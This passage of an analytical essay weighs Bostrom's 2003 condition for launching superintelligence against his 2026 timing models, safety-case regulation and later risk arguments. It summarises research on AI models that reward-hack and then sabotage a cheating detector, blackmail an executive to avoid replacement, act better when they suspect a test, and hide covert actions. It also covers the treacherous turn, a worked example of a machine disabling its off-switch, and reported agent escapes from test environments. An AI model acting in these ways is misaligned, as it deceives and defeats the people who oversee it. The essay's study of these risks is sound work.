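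One way to reconcile the two passages is to apply the first to medicine and the second to AI. Bostrom asked for "maximal speed" only in "at least some fields", and testing a cancer drug doesn't require superintelligence. But in his ethics paper, he expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any foreseeable technology, including the means to eliminate ageing and disease. Superintelligence would then be a way to get life extension sooner, and each week its builders spent making their strong case could mean up to a million more deaths, by his count.

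Another way is to include these deaths in the case itself, since waiting is an alternative to launching and people die during the wait. This works only if "safer" refers to deaths of every kind. If it refers only to existential risk, which Bostrom, in the answer about bans, told readers to minimise, ordinary deaths do not count, and the builders should wait for as long as waiting reduces that risk.

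The argument for caution is strong even if we count every death during a delay. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people died each year, or 0.9% of the world's population in 2003. A year's delay would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.9 percentage points. If builders put that chance at 10%, they would only need to expect a year of safety work to lower it to 9%.

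### Future people and present people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) examined the choice between speed and safety in much more detail. He began with an apparent argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer each second. Simulated people would need less energy, so counting them would make the loss far larger.

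Bostrom then argued that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If the stars could support people for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time. A one-percentage-point chance of extinction would lose just as much on average. He concluded that utilitarians who want as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

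Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, writers who cite the phrase now usually mean the loss from never settling space or from settling it badly.

The conclusion is different for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people, which he thought comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. But some of those people might live long enough to enjoy an enormously better future, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Someone who holds this view must therefore weigh the danger that people die of old age before then against the danger of a catastrophe.

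The FAQ contains both ways of thinking. Bostrom wrote that people are "not disposable" out of concern for those who would die before life extension arrived, but he also advised readers to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, out of concern for humanity's whole future. He did not tell readers that these concerns could lead to very different launch dates.

### Bostrom's calculation in 2026

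More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026) worked out what would be best for people now alive in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He put the death toll at 170,000 a day. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumed that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases average life expectancy when:

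(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the models in which people choose a date are more useful. In the first of these, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. People should launch when the remaining risk *p* has fallen to the point where:

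*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁

Here *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch, and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a recommended wait of about eight months.

That answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom used 2.5% a year, which gives people the right average lifespan but is much too high for the near future, because most people alive today are not close to death. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If the same example uses the actual rate and lets it rise slowly as these people age, the recommended wait is about ten years. The risk at launch would then be about 7%, compared with 19% after a wait of eight months.

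Bostrom's later models assume that safety researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system to study, a benefit he called a "safety windfall". He therefore favoured moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. In many of his examples, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. The builders could use that time to make the case he had asked for in 2003.

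Commenters on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that his choice of moral view largely determined his answer. They pointed out that people now alive also care about their children and about whether humanity has a future. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the view as a complete guide, and that some of his earlier papers had explored the consequences of valuing future people. In a note at the top of the paper, he said he had planned to explore them there too but had left that for later work that "might never get done".

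In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström did not accept this defence. He thought Bostrom was responsible for what he chose to publish first, especially as policymakers might act on it. His worry about how people will use the paper is reasonable, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong.

Another commenter made a more damaging objection to the model itself. Death is the worst outcome in the model, but a few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else forever, and their victims might be worse off than if they had died. Bostrom had already warned in the FAQ about a superintelligence that served only a small group.

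Others asked about alternatives to superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or ordinary longevity medicine would make waiting longer worthwhile, but said longevity research had been slow and very few people chose cryonics. In 2003 he had ranked both as high transhumanist priorities. Success with either would have removed much of the conflict between saving lives and taking care with AI.

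### What a strong case would have to show

The FAQ's launch condition is one sentence long. Bostrom did not say who would judge the builders' case, how strong it would have to be, which alternatives the builders should consider, or who would stop them if they failed to make that case.

Whether a launch meets Bostrom's condition could depend on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose a company believes its system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while a rival is about to launch one with a 30% chance. If launching first would stop the rival, the company can honestly say that launching is safer than waiting. The rival might believe the same with the numbers reversed. Each could then meet the condition, although everyone would be safer if neither launched. An outside judge could ask whether the two might agree to wait, but neither company can make that agreement alone.

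It is also hard to say how much evidence would be enough. In one of his 2026 models, Bostrom assumed that a new system's risk was equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, averaging 50%, and that its chance of failing each safety test equalled its true risk. If the system passes three tests in a row, the estimated risk falls to about 9%, leaving aside any improvements made between tests. A 9% chance of killing everyone is still not a strong case for launching. Real tests could be even less informative, because a dangerous system might recognise them and behave well until its release.

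Some experts doubt that anyone could make a convincing case soon. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and warned that the answers would come too late. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reported that Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hoped that AIs would find a solution, but then the builders would have to rely on AIs before they could make the case for trusting them.

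The people building a superintelligence are poor judges of whether to launch it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher one. Builders can also make honest mistakes. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly convincing themselves that their system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 65%.

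Häggström wanted consent from a solid majority of the world's population. This would respect the people whose lives were at stake, but their interests differ, and a majority vote would still let some people risk the lives of others. Bostrom observed in 2026 that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, while those who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. This is partly why the poorest people might tolerate more risk, as he had suggested in the FAQ.

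Bostrom wanted the case made before anyone ran the program. But researchers have to run an AI to test it, and his later argument for a pause depends on them studying the real system. A sensible version of the rule would therefore require one case for testing the system under tight restrictions and a much stronger one for deploying it.

Other industries have made similar rules work. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require operators of offshore installations to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. A government regulator has to accept the safety case before operations begin. The regulator can draw on decades of accidents, whereas nobody has experience of launching a superintelligence.

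AI researchers have adapted the method. They might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. The first argument cannot apply to a superintelligence, and the second is doubtful if the machine can find ways around the safeguards. Its builders would rely mainly on the third and try to show that its goals were good, which is the hardest claim to test.

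### Rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The European Union gained new powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. Two months later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. By then, OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of its own safety tests.

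| Rule, proposal or decision | Who has to make the case | Who decides | What the case has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's condition in the FAQ, 2003 | Builders | Not stated | Launching is safer than the alternatives |
| British offshore safety cases | Operators | A regulator | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | People who want to lift the ban | Not stated | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
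| EU powers, 2026 | Mainly the European Commission, using information from developers | The Commission | The developer has broken the rules, or the model poses a serious risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | The government | A court | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | The model meets the company's standards |

The Statement on Superintelligence is the closest to Bostrom's condition, but it does not compare the safety of development with that of the alternatives. If delay became very dangerous, for instance because a hostile government was ignoring the ban, the ban would still apply until scientists and the public were satisfied. That makes the rule harder for a company to exploit in a race, but less responsive to the harm that waiting could do.

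The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit products much better than they suit a machine that could take over the planet during testing. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covered such tests. If they are right, a company could run a dangerous system without making a case to the Commission.

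Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by proving in court that a catastrophe was imminent. This reverses the burden of proof, which Bostrom placed on builders. If nobody knew whether a superintelligence was safe, his condition would prevent the launch and the bill would allow it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

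Anthropic's chief executive had taken a more cautious position a month earlier. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He therefore took the harm caused by delay seriously, but still concluded that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

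Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discussed Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which included risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The evaluators might be the most useful for enforcing a launch condition, since they could check a builder's evidence before the public or a court knew that a dangerous model existed.

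OpenAI's decision shows that a company can sometimes hold itself to a condition. Reuters reported in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. But OpenAI chose the standards, judged the results and could have changed either. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

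Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, as Patel explained, the Chinese government might steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. No launch condition can work without good security, because a thief can run the system without making a case to anyone.

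### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it probably will be for the first superintelligence. There are good reasons to place it on the builders, who know most about the system, stand to profit from it, and would be risking the lives of people who have not agreed. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that rules about the burden of proof could be too simplistic, but he was evidently willing to adopt one for a machine that might be impossible to stop.

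The main objection is that no case might ever be strong enough. Bostrom described how a short pause could become permanent if officials kept deciding that today was not the right day to end it, or if each new group of decision-makers had its own reasons to wait. wolajacy argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that a pause would also frighten investors and that progress would be difficult to restart. The amount of money committed to AI makes a complete collapse of investment less likely, but a government could keep a ban for too long.

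A badly designed pause could also increase the danger. Bostrom gave the example of a ban with an exemption for national security, which would move AI work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. He thought it safer for a leading company to use its lead to pause and take extra precautions, because that pause would end when its rivals caught up. This protects against a permanent ban but gives the company very little time if its rivals are only a few months behind.

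He acknowledged that allowing AGI only after it met safety standards might in theory be better than banning it, but thought governments would struggle to define sensible criteria precisely enough. The same objection applies to his own condition from 2003, which contained no criteria.

At 170,000 deaths a day, delaying a safe superintelligence by a year would lead to at most about 62 million deaths. Launching an unsafe one could kill more than eight billion people, as many as would die in about 130 years at that rate. This difference favours making the builders of a superintelligence prove before launch that it is safe, even if that takes several years. But the standard of proof should be achievable, because under an impossible one everyone now alive would die without the treatments that a safe superintelligence might have provided.

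## Which later AI risk arguments the FAQ anticipated and which it missed

Anyone making a strong case for launching a superintelligence today would have to answer several arguments that nobody had fully stated in 2003. The FAQ contains the conclusion of one of these arguments and hints of another. It says almost nothing about how training shapes a machine's goals or whether tests can reveal those goals, two problems that many safety researchers now work on.

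### Goals amounting to indifference

The FAQ comes closest to the later arguments where Bostrom warns that a superintelligence could cause human extinction if it had goals "amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare". Hostile machines were an old theme in fiction, but indifference was a less familiar danger.

The phrase assumes that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still not care about people. Bostrom (2012) defended this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. One of his examples was a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent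 mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

By "intelligence", Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. He argued that this skill does not guarantee moral behavior, whereas Yudkowsky had believed in 1999 that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom pointed out that on David Hume's theory of motivation, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. His argument also holds if Hume was wrong, because even if anyone who fully understood morality would follow it, a machine could be a brilliant planner and lack whatever ability that understanding requires. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan extremely well.

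This is a good defence of the claim that such machines are possible, but it gives little evidence that they are likely. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. Nor does it show that the machines people build will be indifferent to humans, since their builders will be trying to prevent that. It does show that nobody should rely on intelligence alone to make a machine kind to people.

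### Why indifference could be fatal

The FAQ does not explain why an indifferent machine would kill people rather than leave them alone. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) gave the first full explanation. He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being harmed and acquire resources, even if their goals seemed harmless. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

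Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought "drive" was a slightly misleading word because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

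Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody switches it off, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will.

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% chance of success

If the machine can disable the switch without penalty, its chance of success rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting sand.

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to a machine's goals, as he had in 1999, and now listed several exceptions. An agent may do better by actually adopting trustworthy goals if others can read its goals and will deal only with agents they trust. This seems to be what he called the mind-scan case in 1999. An agent might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

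These reasons can be weak. A machine that has to add two numbers gains almost nothing from a second data centre, and one that expects to be caught misbehaving has a reason not to. The argument is strongest for a machine with an ambitious, open-ended goal that people could do little to stop, like the being in the FAQ that could take over the planet.

Bostrom had already imagined a machine that converted the solar system into a calculator, in 2002, and a paperclip maker that resisted any change to its goal, in 2003. These examples contain the main parts of the argument for why a superintelligence's indifference could be fatal. He left both out of the FAQ, which states the danger but doesn't explain it.

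### The difficulty of saying what people want

The FAQ's remedy was to give a superintelligence "friendliness to humans" as its top goal. That goal is very hard to define precisely. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of this problem in 1960, writing that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Yudkowsky developed the argument most fully in a series of essays that included *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind with almost every human value except the dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery, finding a lover or helping a friend, but not care whether any of these things had happened, so it would produce only the feelings. In both cases, one missing value ruins a future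 that is otherwise close to what people want. Yudkowsky also abandoned his 1999 confidence that superintelligences would work out good goals for themselves. He now thought human values came from the particular history of human evolution and would not appear in every possible mind.

Yudkowsky's examples involve machines that pursue their goals as hard as they can and that nobody can correct. A less powerful system, or one that checked with people before acting, could do well with an incomplete list of values. He also accepted that some omissions would do much less damage than others.

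In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser wrote an FAQ for the Singularity Institute, which he soon came to direct. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the text is now called the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. It presents the problem through short examples. A machine built to minimise suffering might kill everyone, because the dead do not suffer. One built to maximise pleasure might rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. If a machine's designers defined harm as frustrating people's desires, it could avoid harm by changing the desires.

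A reader objected to the last example in the comments on *Singularity FAQ*, Muehlhauser's announcement on LessWrong. People want to keep their desires, so changing them would frustrate a desire. Another commenter replied that it depends on whose desires count, and when:

- If the machine must satisfy whoever exists in the future, it can make those people easy to satisfy.
- If it must satisfy the desires people have on the day it starts, nobody can ever usefully change their mind.
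- If it keeps updating its goal to match people's current desires, it will use today's desires to decide whether to continue updating. Future people may want something different, which would make the world worse by today's standards, so it will stop updating and treat today's desires as permanent.

The objector was right that a goal protecting people's present desires would rule out crude rewiring. But the other commenter pointed out that a machine could still change minds through very persuasive conversation or by influencing which philosophers people met.

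The FAQ does not mention any of this, and Bostrom's ethics paper left the definition of friendliness open. The problem has since changed, because language models can discuss harm, consent and kindness in detail without anyone having to write out the definitions. Their developers still have to make them act on what they understand, which was Bostrom's point to Brown in 1999.

### Goals that nobody wrote

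Two of the FAQ's answers do not fit together well. In one, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might learn from experience as an infant does, and in the other he asked for a "clear goal structure". In the August 1998 draft, he had presented learning as a convenience because people would not have to program the superintelligence. He did not explain how a machine that learned everything else from experience would get its top goal.

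In the ethics paper, Bostrom called for a "definite, declarative goal-structure", which states the machine's goal explicitly. Programmers can write such a goal into a conventional program, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no single one of them is the goal. Muehlhauser noted this problem in 2011, writing that many designs, including neural networks, would have no "slot" for a goal such as friendliness.

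Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave the first full account of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training favours systems that score well, but a system may do so by pursuing either the goal its trainers intended or a different goal that leads to the same behaviour during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated the second possibility by training an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played skilfully, but it had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin.

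Muehlhauser told a similar story about a program that appeared to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed all their tanks under cloud. A commenter on *Singularity FAQ* objected that this was a textbook error, which engineers routinely correct, and so a poor illustration of a fundamental problem. Muehlhauser disagreed. The researchers could correct the tank program by taking more photographs, but that method works only if engineers can collect examples of the conditions in which the system will operate. They cannot do this in advance for a world transformed by a superintelligence.

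In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on how far such errors can spread. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not in longer tasks it carried out on its own. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misconduct.

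The researchers had made cheating unusually easy, so the 12% figure does not describe the models that companies release. The result still counts against the FAQ's hope for a clear goal structure, because the model's behaviour depended on how it interpreted its training, and its developers discovered its tendencies only by testing it. The experiment also does not show that the model consistently pursued one hidden goal. That may be reassuring, since an agent with muddled goals is less likely to carry out a long plan against people. But Bostrom's argument that a friendly machine would protect its own friendliness also requires a definite top goal, so it offers little reassurance about such an agent.

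### Good behaviour during tests

If people cannot read a machine's goal, they have to infer it from what the machine does. Bostrom wanted builders to make the case that a superintelligence was safe before running it, but he did not mention in the FAQ that a dangerous machine might strengthen that case by behaving well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described this possibility as the treacherous turn, in which a machine with bad goals cooperates while it is weak and attacks once people can no longer stop it.

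Muehlhauser had made the same point briefly in 2011, writing that weak AIs with many different motivations could do better by faking benevolence until they became powerful. This follows from instrumental convergence. If a machine expects people to retrain or delete it once they discover its goal, it has a reason to hide the goal.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in an experiment published in June 2025. In one scenario, a model controlled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This difference suggests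 that tests can make a model look safer than it is. The researchers had deliberately left the models few good alternatives, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models would attempt blackmail in a real office.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wrote rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding important information, and trained models to reason about those rules before acting. In results published in September 2025, the rate of covert actions across 26 tests, many of them unlike the training, fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to remark that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

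Rules that a model consults before acting are the closest current equivalent of the explicit goal Bostrom wanted. But following those rules is also a learned behavior, so developers have to test whether the model does it. With the goal structure Bostrom had in mind, developers could have inspected the goal directly.

### Races between developers

The FAQ discusses arms races in nanotechnology and nuclear weapons, and in its answer about posthuman society Bostrom called for a world order that could prevent dangerous ones. He did not apply the idea to companies or governments building AI, and he described the duties of a superintelligence's "would-be creator" as if there would be only one. Yudkowsky had already hinted at the problem during the 1999 dispute, when he concluded that other people would build selfish AIs and that he would have to build his own first.

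Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team can work faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins. Suppose a careful project takes five years and has a 5% chance of disaster, while a careless one takes four years and has a 20% chance. Two equally skilled teams would be safer if both were careful. But if one expects the other to be careless, being careful achieves nothing, because the careless team will finish first and everyone will face the 20% risk anyway.

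In the model, danger rises with the number of teams and with the hostility between them. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take fewer safety precautions to catch up. The model leaves out agreements and inspections, which could change the result, but it is still a serious objection to the FAQ's advice to pursue superintelligence vigorously, since each team can follow that advice only by going faster than the others.

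### Losing influence gradually

The arguments so far all involve a machine that might seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger, in which people hand over work and decisions to AI one step at a time. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines could fill most of those roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have less power to insist. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company that automated a job could be acting sensibly.

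The FAQ takes nearly the opposite view. Bostrom relied on laws and institutions to protect unenhanced people from stronger neighbours, and did not consider that the institutions might stop needing those people. Two works he cited in his answers about danger contained versions of the idea. Joy had quoted Kaczynski on people becoming too dependent on machines to switch them off. The existential risks that Bostrom's 2002 paper called "whimpers" were also gradual, although they came after a posthuman civilisation had arisen. The FAQ's definition of existential risk is broad enough to cover a permanent loss of human influence, but none of its examples is gradual.

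One objection is that people do not have to be productive to be safe, since many countries protect retired people and children well. But these groups live among working adults who care about them, and retired people also vote. In Kulveit's scenario, nearly everyone would be like a pensioner, with no human workforce to support them. Their safety would depend on whether votes and property rights still worked when nobody needed their labour, and no society has tested whether they would.

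### How later introductions answered the same questions

The FAQ format suited the subject. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used it to introduce newcomers to superintelligence in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Question | Bostrom, 2003 | Muehlhauser, 2011 | Alexander, 2016 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
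|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why might a superintelligence harm people? | Careless or malicious designers give it the wrong goals | Almost any goal gives it reasons to take resources that people need | It pursues its goal in ways its designers did not expect | Training gives it strange goals that nobody chose |
| What should people do? | Make friendliness its top goal, and make a strong case before launch | Work out what friendliness is and how to build a machine that keeps it as a goal | Start work on the problem before human-level AI arrives | Stop development by international agreement |

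Muehlhauser treated the question about threats to unenhanced people as a design problem, whereas Bostrom had answered it mainly with remarks about society. He considered and rejected the obvious solutions. Filters that block harmful actions would "pit human design skills against superintelligence", and the machine would treat them as obstacles. A list of forbidden actions would never be long enough. He compared it to a cake recipe that tells the cook not to use avocados, a toaster or vegetables. Confinement would fail in the long run because owners would be tempted to give the machine more access and other laboratories would build their own.

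Alexander made the simpler point that a superintelligence confined to a sealed cave would be useless unless people acted on its advice. If they asked it for a cancer cure and injected the result into millions of patients, it would no longer be confined. The 2003 FAQ does not discuss confinement, even though Bostrom had debated it in 1999 and covered it in his ethics paper.

Bostrom and Alexander both answered people who thought it was too early to worry. Bostrom wrote that people should work on present and future problems at the same time, and that so few were working on the future ones that one more person could make a significant difference. Alexander replied to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander imagined 100 colonists whose numbers doubled every twenty years on a planet with room for ten billion.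 If they ignored the problem until Mars was three quarters full, they would have only about eight years left to solve it, after more than five centuries of warning. (Alexander miscalculated this as six years.) This is a better answer than Bostrom's because it explains why a distant problem can need early work. But it depends on early work being useful, and people who understand little about a future technology may prepare for the wrong thing.

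Yudkowsky and Soares centred their argument on training. They wrote that companies grow AIs rather than design them in detail, so an AI's preferences may match what its trainers wanted only by accident. Anthropic's 2025 experiment supports their view that training can be unpredictable. It doesn't establish the book's near-certainty that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, since a small change to the instructions prevented most of the damage in the same experiment.

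Their proposed policy differs more from the FAQ than their account of the risk does. They want governments to monitor every large collection of AI chips, and have suggested that the limit for unmonitored use might be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Twenty-two years earlier, Yudkowsky had helped edit the FAQ, which recommended developing superintelligence as vigorously as possible.

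### Anticipation and influence

Despite these resemblances, there is little evidence that the Transhumanist FAQ shaped the later debate. Muehlhauser's FAQ cites Bostrom's 1998 paper on superintelligence and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* among its 62 references, but not the Transhumanist FAQ. It defines superintelligence in almost the same words as the Transhumanist FAQ, but takes them from the 1998 paper. Alexander wrote that he had loosely adapted his explanations from Bostrom's 2014 book.

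The FAQ's answers about AI mostly summarized existing work. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good, the hardware estimates partly from Moravec, and the idea of friendliness as a top goal from Yudkowsky. Bostrom did his most original thinking about risk in his papers, which researchers later cited. The FAQ may have introduced the ideas to people who then read the papers, but bibliographies would rarely show this.

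The FAQ resembles the later arguments partly because some of the same people worked on both. Bostrom wrote the FAQ and later gave the standard statements of orthogonality and the treacherous turn. Yudkowsky edited it and later wrote about the fragility of value. Bostrom's 2012 paper also contains a small trace of the old mailing lists. It describes hypothetical software agents that exchange memories and skills so freely that they form a "functional soup", and cites a 1997 work by Alexander Chislenko, whom Humanity+ lists among the people who inspired the first FAQ.

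The same circle also influenced the companies that build AI, and helped start the race to build superintelligence despite worrying about it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had long followed Yudkowsky's writing, and Alexander quoted Legg calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors.

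Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of political thought, described how transhumanists' picture of the future changed in a 2021 chapter called "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat". The two versions of the FAQ fit that description, since the dangers take up much more of the 2003 text than of the drafts. But it was mainly the emphasis that changed, because Bostrom had already listed extinction among the possible results of new technology in July 1998. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traced the idea of human extinction back to the Enlightenment. On his account, the transhumanists gave new reasons for a fear that was already about two centuries old.

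### Whether the ancestry discredits the arguments

In their 2024 article on TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence through transhumanism to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argued that leading transhumanist thinkers had inherited eugenic ideals, and that talk of saving humanity from superintelligence diverts attention from people AI systems already harm.

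Some of the history supports them. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom's 2002 paper briefly discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity could become less intelligent because less talented people had more children, although he thought genetic engineering would make this irrelevant. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropians list in the 1990s.

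The FAQ condemned the coercive eugenics of the past. Bostrom rejected its "racialist and classist assumptions" and wrote that parents should decide whether to use genetic technology. But he added that one could argue they have a moral responsibility to use it for their children's health, and he acknowledged that some disability activists would call subsidies for such choices eugenic. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether coercion was the only thing wrong with eugenics.

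None of this decides whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The argument from indifference requires a very capable machine whose goals leave people out, and a reason for it to take resources that people need. Neither requirement depends on a view about human enhancement. Wiener had no connection with the extropians, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern neural networks, came to similar worries late in their careers.

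The origins of a belief can still affect how much weight to give people's agreement on it. If a hundred researchers share a belief because they read the same few authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately. Origins may also explain which problems a community chose to study. The FAQ has an answer about superintelligent machines but none about biased software or workers who lose their jobs to automation. Those omissions deserve criticism whether or not its answer about superintelligence is right.

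Transhumanism affects the assessment of superintelligence's benefits more than the assessment of its risks. Bostrom thought superintelligence was worth a considerable risk partly because he hoped it would give people extremely long lives and the chance to become posthuman. Someone who does not want that future has less to gain and should accept less risk. Rejecting transhumanism can therefore strengthen the case for caution about AI.

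Gebru and Torres also made an argument that does not depend on intellectual ancestry. Engineers normally test a product against a definite purpose, but a system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can say what would count as adequate testing. Gebru and Torres recommended building systems for well-defined tasks instead. Their argument is a serious objection to Bostrom's launch condition, because the builders of a superintelligence would have to show that it was safe in situations they could not list.
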